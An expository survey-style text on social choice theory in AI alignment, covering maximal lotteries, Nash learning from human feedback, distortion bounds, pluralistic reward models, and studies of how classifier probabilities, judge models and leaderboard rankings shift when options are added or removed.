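Brandl and Brandt cite experiments that support this account of how people compare lotteries, and point out that people often violate expected utility theory too. But if principals and the group must maximise expected utility, Arrow's conditions and equal treatment are compatible only when every principal sorts the options into just acceptable and unacceptable, and the rule is then approval voting. So the theorem recovers Arrow's conditions by giving up transitivity and most of what people could express about risk. Independence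 here also applies only to sets that contain every lottery over some of the options. Requiring it for every convex set of lotteries would bring the impossibility back.

### Nash learning from human feedback

In 2024 Munos and colleagues proposed training a language model by playing this kind of game. Developers first fit a *preference model*, which takes two responses to a prompt and predicts the probability that a rater prefers the first. Because it doesn't give each response a score of its own, it can represent a cycle. The language model then generates responses that compete with those of an opponent, typically an earlier or modified version of itself, and training makes the winning responses more likely. The target is

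$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a rater prefers a response from π to one from π′.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues pointed out that, for one prompt with a finite list of responses, this target is a maximal lottery. Hollender and Kraiczy explain that using the margin instead of the winning probability doesn't change the best strategies, because the margin is twice the winning probability minus 1.

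In practice developers also penalise drift from the starting model. Halpern and colleagues write the payoff as

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

where a larger τ means a stronger penalty. This game has a unique equilibrium. If the policy can take any form, the equilibrium satisfies

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi)/\tau}$$

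Standard RLHF has a solution of the same form, with the fitted reward in place of y's win rate against the tuned model's own responses. A strong penalty keeps those responses close to the starting model's, so the result again depends on what the starting model tends to say. In the five-principal profile, with three equally likely responses at the start, the equilibrium is:

| Penalty τ | A | B | C |
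|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 37% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 64% | 31% | 5% |
| 0.01 | Almost 100% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

B is ahead of A whenever the tuned model produces C more than a fifth of the time, which happens here when τ is above about 0.43. If C is unavailable, A is ahead for every τ. So a strong enough penalty restores the dependence on C that the maximal lottery avoids. The result about removing options with zero probability also no longer helps, because every response the starting model can produce keeps some probability.

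### Distortion

Maximal lotteries use only the direction of each person's preferences, so they may choose something with a low average utility. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how bad this can get. The *distortion* of a method is the worst-case ratio of the best possible average utility to the average utility the method achieves:

$$\text{distortion} = \sup_{\text{populations}} \frac{\text{best possible average utility}}{\text{average utility achieved}}$$

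A distortion of 2 guarantees at least half the best possible average. If drift is limited, the comparison is with the best policy within that limit.

The analysis assumes that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model, choosing x over y with probability σ(η(u(x) − u(y))). A larger η means that people make fewer mistakes. The number of comparisons goes to infinity. The analysis also treats one prompt at a time, so it leaves out errors a model makes when generalising between prompts.

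If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\rho = \frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\eta}}{1 - e^{-\eta}}$$

when there are many responses. Suppose people choose something worth 1 over something worth 0 in 99% of cases, which makes η about 4.6 and ρ about 2.34. Now let 2.3% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special response at 0 and the others at 0.01. Every pair then splits evenly. No method can tell which response is special, although its average utility is 0.023 and that of the others is 0.0098.

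Nash learning achieves this bound exactly, with or without a limit on drift. The proof replaces the logistic curve with straight lines. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

$$\sigma(\eta(u - v)) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \eta\,(L u - \ell v), \qquad L = \tfrac{1}{4}, \quad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\eta) - \frac{1}{2}}{\eta}$$

Let u be a person's utility for a response from the Nash policy, and v their utility for a response from the policy with the highest average utility. The left side of the inequality, averaged over people and responses, can't be negative, because the Nash policy doesn't lose to any permitted rival. So L times the Nash policy's average utility is at least ℓ times the highest average, which means the highest average is at most L/ℓ = ρ times the Nash policy's.

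| Method | No limit on drift | With a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | ρ, or about η/2 for large η | ρ |
| Standard RLHF | More than ρ and at most ρ²; at least about η for large η | Can grow exponentially with η |

With η at 4.6, Nash learning guarantees at least 43% of the best average utility. Standard RLHF without a drift limit guarantees at least 18%, because the Borda argument has to use the straight-line bound twice, which squares the factor.

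The exponential result requires a particular mismatch between the data and the starting model. Suppose 95% of people value response c at 1, a at 0.22 and b at 0, while the other 5% value b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Raters see c about a hundred times as often as a or b. Against c, b wins 5.9% of comparisons and a wins 5.1%, so the fitted reward ranks b above a, although about 70% of people would choose a over b. If the starting model almost never produces c, and the drift limit prevents it from learning to, tuning moves it towards b, even though b's average utility is 0.05 and a's is 0.21.

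This mismatch doesn't arise when developers sample the comparisons from the starting model itself. Gölz and colleagues don't determine RLHF's distortion in that case, and their only lower bound for it is the one that applies without a drift limit. Reusing comparisons of other models' responses is riskier, because if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit at any η. The bound for Nash learning still holds in that case.

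The bounds rise as raters become more accurate, because when people hardly ever make mistakes, their choices reveal almost nothing about how much they care. As η falls towards zero, ρ falls to 1, but the developer then needs far more comparisons to detect any preference amid the noise.

Distortion also depends on where zero is set on the utility scale. Adding 0.5 to every utility in the example with one special response lowers the ratio from 2.34 to about 1.03 without changing anyone's choices. A ratio makes sense if zero means that a response is worthless. It is harder to interpret if every response does some harm, or if zero means different things for different people.

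The guarantee covers the population's average and can leave some groups badly served. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend it to systems that know something about their users and can use a different lottery for each. One can solve a separate game for each group if the groups don't overlap. When they do overlap, a user may belong to several groups but can receive only one lottery, and K groups can produce up to 2^K combinations of membership. Their algorithm finds one policy that asymptotically meets the bound ρ for every group, measured against the best single lottery for that group. The data it needs grow only with the logarithm of the number of groups, and in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person, the ratio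 for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning, both well below the worst case.

### Randomness, cost and approximation

Many people would object to an assistant that settles an important question by lottery. Brandl and colleagues accept that a lottery would be highly controversial in a presidential election, for example. They think it suits choices that a group makes repeatedly, such as where colleagues have lunch or which song a radio station plays next, because luck evens out over time. When an agent must take one irreversible action, there are no later draws to even out the luck. In the 20-principal example, it would choose C with probability 1/6, although 13 of the 20 principals prefer B to C.

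How often this matters depends on how often there is no Condorcet winner. In simulations that Brandl and colleagues cite, with 15 voters and a common spatial model of preferences, a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options but only 59% of the time with 50. A language model has many more than 50 possible responses. It usually generates text by random sampling anyway, so people would hardly notice a lottery over ways of answering a harmless question, though they would notice one over whether to refuse a dangerous request.

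One could also object that maximal lotteries are not random enough, because a 51% majority gets its way every time. In the five-principal profile, two people always get the action they like least, while random dictatorship would give them their favourite 40% of the time. Principals can also gain by misreporting their preferences, as Gibbard's theorem on lotteries implies.

Nash learning requires more from the data and the training process than fitting one score per response. A hundred responses have a hundred scores but form 4,950 pairs. Training doesn't need to compare every pair, since it can concentrate on responses that the current model is likely to give. In the analysis by Brodkey and colleagues, the number of comparisons sufficient for a given accuracy is proportional to 4,950 if the pairs are chosen at random, but to 99 if each pair includes a response drawn from the current model.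 Choosing pairs the second way requires raters to judge new pairs during training instead of labelling a dataset once.

A real system will only approximate the equilibrium, but the guarantee on average utility weakens slowly as the error grows. If no rival beats the trained policy by more than ε, the guaranteed average falls by at most 2ε/η. With ε at 0.01 and η at 4.6, this is about 0.004 on the scale from 0 to 1. However, small errors can determine which response users see. In the example with A′, always choosing A′ loses to B by only 0.01, and always choosing B loses to A by only 0.01, so an approximate method could return either and count as a success.

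### Keeping several reward models

A developer can keep several reward models that disagree instead of training one policy to play a game. The usual method sorts raters into clusters, by demographic group or by their pattern of answers, and fits a reward model to each cluster. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a method that needs no clusters. It fits a small set of weighted reward models so that, for each pair of responses, the total weight of the models that score the first higher matches the share of raters who prefer it.

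Two rewards are enough to reproduce the five principals' pairwise preferences. One ranks the actions A, B, C and has a weight of 60%, and the other ranks them B, C, A and has a weight of 40%. This gives 60% who prefer A to B, 60% who prefer A to C, and a unanimous preference for B over C. No single Bradley-Terry reward can reproduce all three proportions. Each of the two rewards can guide its own coherent policy.

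The developer still has to decide how to use the policies. The system could show the user several answers, combine them into a compromise, let the user pick a policy, or choose one at random each time. If the policies are strongly tuned, random choice would give A 60% of the time and B 40%, as random dictatorship does. Removing C wouldn't change those shares. Halpern and colleagues see this as a way to keep a model's answers varied over repeated use, since strong tuning on a single reward tends to make them less varied.

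Different sets of rewards can match the same pairwise data. In the 20-principal example, the principals' own rankings put B first with a weight of 45% and C first with a weight of 15%. But the margins would be the same if eight principals ranked the actions A, B, C, five ranked them B, C, A, four ranked them C, B, A and three ranked them C, A, B. B would then be first with a weight of 25% and C with 35%. A developer who draws a policy at random therefore needs another reason to prefer one set of rewards, or data that link several answers from the same person. The maximal lottery is the same in both cases because it depends only on the margins.

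## Tests of option-set dependence in AI systems

Aggregation rules take the principals' preferences as given, but if the principals are AI models, listing another option may change those preferences. Suppose five models vote between A and B, and A wins by 3 to 2. Somebody then adds C, and one of A's supporters ranks B above A. B now wins by 3 to 2, even if C has no effect on how the rule compares A and B. In the Borda example, C reversed the ranking of A and B although nobody had changed their mind about them, so the rule caused the reversal.

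Researchers have looked for these two effects separately. Tests on single models show whether the preferences that go into a rule stay stable when the options change. Studies of benchmarks and leaderboards show whether the combined ranking stays stable when the options change but the underlying scores or votes do not.

### Adding labels to a classification question

Jev is a commercial model that takes a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested it with 299,463 calls. They registered their hypotheses and froze the test items and analysis code before they began measuring.

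The texts were messages to a bank, requests to a virtual assistant and news stories, and Jev had to pick the label that described each one. Call the correct label A and its strongest wrong rival B. The researchers first offered only A and B, then added a third label and measured the change in

$$\log \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

which should be zero under Luce's ratio condition. They measured it on the 647 texts, out of 2,500, where Jev had given both labels at least 5% when choosing from the full list. Jev's answers vary slightly between identical calls, so they also repeated the calls and subtracted this random variation. The table shows the results for the bank messages.

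| Added label | Typical change in log-odds | How often the top label changed |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated news topic | 0.20 | 5.6% |
| A random banking label | 0.20 | 5.8% |
| The label most similar to A | 0.31 | 5.3% |
| The label most similar to B | 0.32 | 5.4% |
| A paraphrase of B | 0.52 | 14.7% |

The last column covers all 1,000 bank messages, including the easy ones. Repeating an identical call changed the top label about 1% of the time.

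A change of 0.3 in the log-odds turns a 70% probability for A into 63% or 76%. Jev gave the unrelated news topic a probability of at most 0.1%, so even an option with almost no probability can affect the odds between the others. Adding one label hardly changed accuracy. The shifts therefore matter most to anyone who uses the probabilities themselves, for example by adding them up across several models or acting only when one exceeds a threshold.

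Adding the paraphrase of B had the largest effect, but not all of that effect is a fault. On average, A's probability fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%, while B's fell from 34.4% to 23.6% and the paraphrase got 12.4%. If a model satisfied the ratio condition and treated the paraphrase as a new rival as strong as B, A's probability would have fallen to about 49%. Jev's violation of the ratio condition here is roughly what clone independence requires. Some of the changes in the top label may also be harmless switches from B to its paraphrase.

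Longer lists moved the odds further. With 255 options, the typical change was 0.80 when the researchers added labels from the same task first, and 1.02 when they added unrelated ones first. The unrelated labels also lowered accuracy from 85.3% to 81.4%. Putting up to 128 other questions in the same call had no measurable effect, so the interference comes only from options in the same question.

Rajput and colleagues also tried asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option. The scores then changed by no more than 0.02 when the list changed, but choosing the option with the highest score was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than asking Jev to choose from the list. With 128 options, the accuracy was 69% instead of 85%. This loss of accuracy matters for aggregation because adding up scores on a fixed scale, one of the few methods that satisfy option-set consistency, needs scores that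 do not depend on the list.

Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, repeated the test on Laya, an open model with the same kind of input and output. They lengthened each list in steps, from two options to as many as 35, keeping the earlier options each time. Each doubling of the list multiplied the odds of the correct option over a fixed rival by between about 1.3 and 8 (a rise of 0.24 to 2.07 in log-odds), depending on the version of the model and the set of questions.

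For Jev, by contrast, long lists of unrelated labels moved the odds slightly against the correct answer, so a correction that works for one model could make another worse. Laya's design helps explain the dependence. Its internal representations of the options influence one another before it scores them. It also divides the scores by a number that depends on the list's length, which would change the odds even if the scores stayed the same.

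Both tests used questions with a correct answer, and in the Laya test another language model wrote and labelled the texts. The tests show that a model's probabilities can depend on the list of options, but they don't measure how much its answers would change on a question where people want different things.

### Survey answers and judgements of quality

There is less evidence about values. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) describes work Johnson did at Google in 2022 with LaMDA and PaLM, two language models since retired. She compared the models' answers with the answers people in different countries gave to the World Values Survey. One question asked how important family is in your life. With "not at all important" among the options, she writes, a model might assign 84% probability to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". Without that option, the figures might be 75% and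 15%, even though the deleted answer had received very little probability.

In this example, the odds between the two remaining answers fall from 12:1 to 5:1, a change of 0.88 in log-odds. That is larger than any change Rajput and colleagues found from adding one label to Jev's list. But Johnson gives it as an illustration, without a sample size or a measure of random variation, so it is best treated as an anecdote. The result is also puzzling because her scoring method finds the likelihood of each answer given the question, then rescales the likelihoods to add up to 100%. Rescaling can't change the ratio of two answers, so the effect would have to come from a prompt that listed the possible answers, or from some other difference between the runs.

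In a more careful test, language models judged the quality of answers, which is closer to what raters do in RLHF. For *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 200 prompts from eight models, some of which were versions of one another. Four other models then picked the best of two or three answers, making 138,400 judgements in total.

Suppose a judge is choosing among three answers. The first comes from one version of Llama and the second from an unrelated model. If the third comes from another version of Llama, it should take votes mainly from the first. Bakshi and colleagues compared this case with one where the third answer came from an unrelated model of similar strength. The log-odds of the second answer over the first were higher by 0.10 on average when the third came from Llama, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.16. If the two Llama answers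 had been perfect substitutes and all the models equally popular, the increase would have been log 2, or 0.69.

Even this small effect may come partly from pooling different prompts. Related models tend to do well on the same prompts, so the pooled choices can violate the ratio condition even if a judge satisfies it on every prompt, just as a group can violate it when each member satisfies it. When the researchers compared choices within each prompt, the average increase was only 0.03 and the interval included zero, although two of the four judges still showed a clear effect.

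### Tasks that require comparing the options

Some questions can't be answered by scoring each option separately. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?*, give the example of picking the median from a set of numbers. The median of 2, 5 and 8 is 5, but if 1 replaces 8, the median is 2. If a model scores each number separately, the scores for 2 and 5 don't change between the two sets, so the model must rank them the same way both times and get at least one median wrong.

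The correct answers here violate option-set consistency too. The median of 1, 2, 5, 8 and 9 is 5, but removing 8 and 9, neither of which was chosen, changes it to 2. A person who asks an assistant for a medium-priced hotel wants the choice to depend on the other options in this way.

Li and colleagues then tested whether models make good use of seeing the other options. They trained versions of one small language model, with 2 billion parameters, to score options either separately or together, and ran them on five benchmarks of agent decisions, such as which tool to use. Neither approach was better on every benchmark. On one set of choices, the best separate scorer was right 63% of the time and the best joint scorer 42%. When the models had to pick a function to call, the figures were 91% and 93%.

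On the median task, a joint scorer without special training was right only 36% of the time when the numbers fell outside the ranges its training might have covered. Replacing a tenth of its training data with examples of two comparison tasks, one of them the median task, raised this to 81%. So a model given the whole list can still fail to compare the options properly, which fits the pattern in Jev's errors.

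The median argument justifies some dependence on the list, but not all of the dependence that Rajput and colleagues measured. Adding the label "stolen card" could reasonably change how a model reads "lost card", since it suggests that "lost card" doesn't cover theft. It is hard to think of a similar reason why adding a sports or world news topic should affect the choice between two banking labels.

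### Benchmarks that combine several tasks or metrics

A benchmark that ranks AI models on several tasks works like an election in which the tasks are the voters and the models are the options. In 2024, Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt applied Arrow's theorem to such benchmarks. They found a trade-off between diversity and stability, and showed that adding an irrelevant model can change the order of the others when a benchmark combines rankings. The trade-off makes sense because an added model can change the order only if the tasks disagree. If every task ranks the models identically, any reasonable rule returns that ranking whichever models are included.

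Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for such changes in HELM MMLU, which records how 23 language models performed on exam questions in 57 subjects. They treated metrics such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters. On the formal logic exam, accuracy ranks three of the models GPT-4, Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5. Time ranks them Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and length ranks them GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen1.5. These rankings form Condorcet's cycle, and the researchers found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

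Averaging the ranks, as the Borda rule does, avoids cycles but lets other models affect how any two compare. In high school world history, Claude 3 Opus came third among 15 models, ahead of Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. The researchers then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all of them. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude's speed rank by one place and left GPT-3.5's unchanged. Claude fell to fifth overall, behind both Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. The researchers found such reversals in 44 subjects.

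These counts don't show how common the problem is, because they come from a search for at least one example per subject, and 23 models can form 1,771 groups of three. To measure how often it occurs, Gordienko and colleagues examined 83 sets of models, most with only three to five members, under 42 combinations of metrics. Majority comparison gave a consistent ranking in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings.

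They also checked three conditions that guarantee a consistent majority ranking, given an odd number of metrics for the first two:

- The metrics' rankings are single-peaked.
- Any group of models can be split in two so that each metric puts one part entirely above or entirely below the other.
- No two metrics disagree about more than one pair of models.

At least one condition held in all 57 subjects for 46% of the combinations of models and metrics. It depended heavily on which metrics the benchmark used:

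| Three metrics | Single-peaked | Consistent majority ranking |
|---|---|---|
| All measure accuracy | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two measure accuracy, one efficiency | 82.39% | 99.94% |
| One measures accuracy, two efficiency | 39.79% | 80.84% |

The first two rows are less encouraging than they look because the accuracy metrics nearly always agree. These metrics differ mainly in how strictly they match a model's output to the correct answer, and when they hold two of the three votes, they settle almost every comparison. In the last row, which is the better guide to a benchmark that balances different goals, majority comparison failed to give a ranking about one time in five. Results also vary between benchmarks. On OpenML, a collection of machine learning datasets, only four of 80 datasets met any of the conditions, though 40 had a consistent majority ranking anyway.

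Adding a model to a consistent majority ranking does not change the order of the existing models unless the new model creates a cycle, so a benchmark designer has to check the rankings again after each addition.

To get one ranking for all 57 subjects, Gordienko and colleagues propose choosing the subject ranking that best preserves what groups of subjects have in common. Their three conditions don't prevent this choice from changing when a model is added. Suppose two of three subjects rank model A above model B, so the method ranks A first. Model C is then added, and the subjects' rankings become: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two subjects still rank A above B, but all three rankings are now tied.

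Removing a task or metric removes a voter, not a model, so no condition on the option set requires the result to stay the same. But a ranking that depends on exactly which questions were asked deserves less trust. Gordienko and colleagues resampled the exam questions in cases where accuracy, time and length gave a consistent majority ranking. The winner still beat every other model in 87% of the samples, and the whole ranking stayed the same in 76%.

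### Leaderboards based on people's votes

On Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site fits Bradley-Terry scores to the votes, as developers do for a reward model. A model's score can therefore depend on which opponents it has faced.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested this on about 100,000 votes for 55 models. They removed one family of models at a time, such as all versions of Claude, and ranked the rest again. The largest effect on a model's rank was between one and four places. Removing a family also removes many votes, which adds noise, so for comparison they removed the same number of votes at random. The noise explained some of the changes, but removing the ChatGPT, Llama or Command-R family moved some models further than random removal did.

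Bakshi and colleagues found that giving each model a single score understates how often the stronger of two related models wins. In 1.8 million votes from the same site, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the comparisons where voters picked a winner, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Across the data, the log-odds between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as large as the scores implied, relative to unrelated pairs. Related models give similar answers, so the researchers suggest that voters compare them on the few details that differ, where one is more often clearly better.

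Correcting for this hardly affected the ranking. No model moved more than three places, and no two related models swapped order, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. The correction is more useful to a company that wants to know how often its new version beats the old one, though direct votes between the two would measure that better.

A shift of four places out of 55 is modest, but it can decide which model comes first. Rankings can change more when the removal isn't limited to one family, or when companies choose what to submit. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) cites *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) as showing that private testing, uneven amounts of data, and decisions about which models to include can distort rankings.

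### Groups of language models that vote

Developers sometimes give the same question to several language models, or to several copies of one model, and combine the answers. Zhao, Wang and Peng surveyed 52 such systems in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* (2024) and found that most used either plurality voting or a single agent that made the final decision.

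Plurality voting is risky when the agents write their own answers, because different wordings of the same answer can split its support. Letting a single agent decide avoids vote splitting, but the result is then only as stable as that agent's preferences. The tests on Jev and Laya suggest that these preferences can depend on which options are listed.

It is hard to find published tests in which a group of AI agents or principals votes again after an option is added or removed. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues designed elections for language models to test whether a model misreports its ranking, not whether the ranking changes with the options. Bakshi and colleagues did change the options given to four judges, but they analysed each judge's choices and averaged the effects without holding a vote.

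A test with three counts could show whether a change in the ranking comes from the voting rule or from the agents' own preferences. Suppose five agents rank A, B and C, and the Borda rule puts B first. The researcher crosses C off the same ballots and counts again. If A now wins, the rule caused the change, because each ballot still ranks A and B in the same order. The researcher then asks the agents to vote again with only A and B as options. If this result differs from the second count by more than repeated votes normally do, the agents' preferences depend on whether C is listed. Changing the voting rule could prevent a reversal caused by the rule, but not one caused by the agents' preferences.
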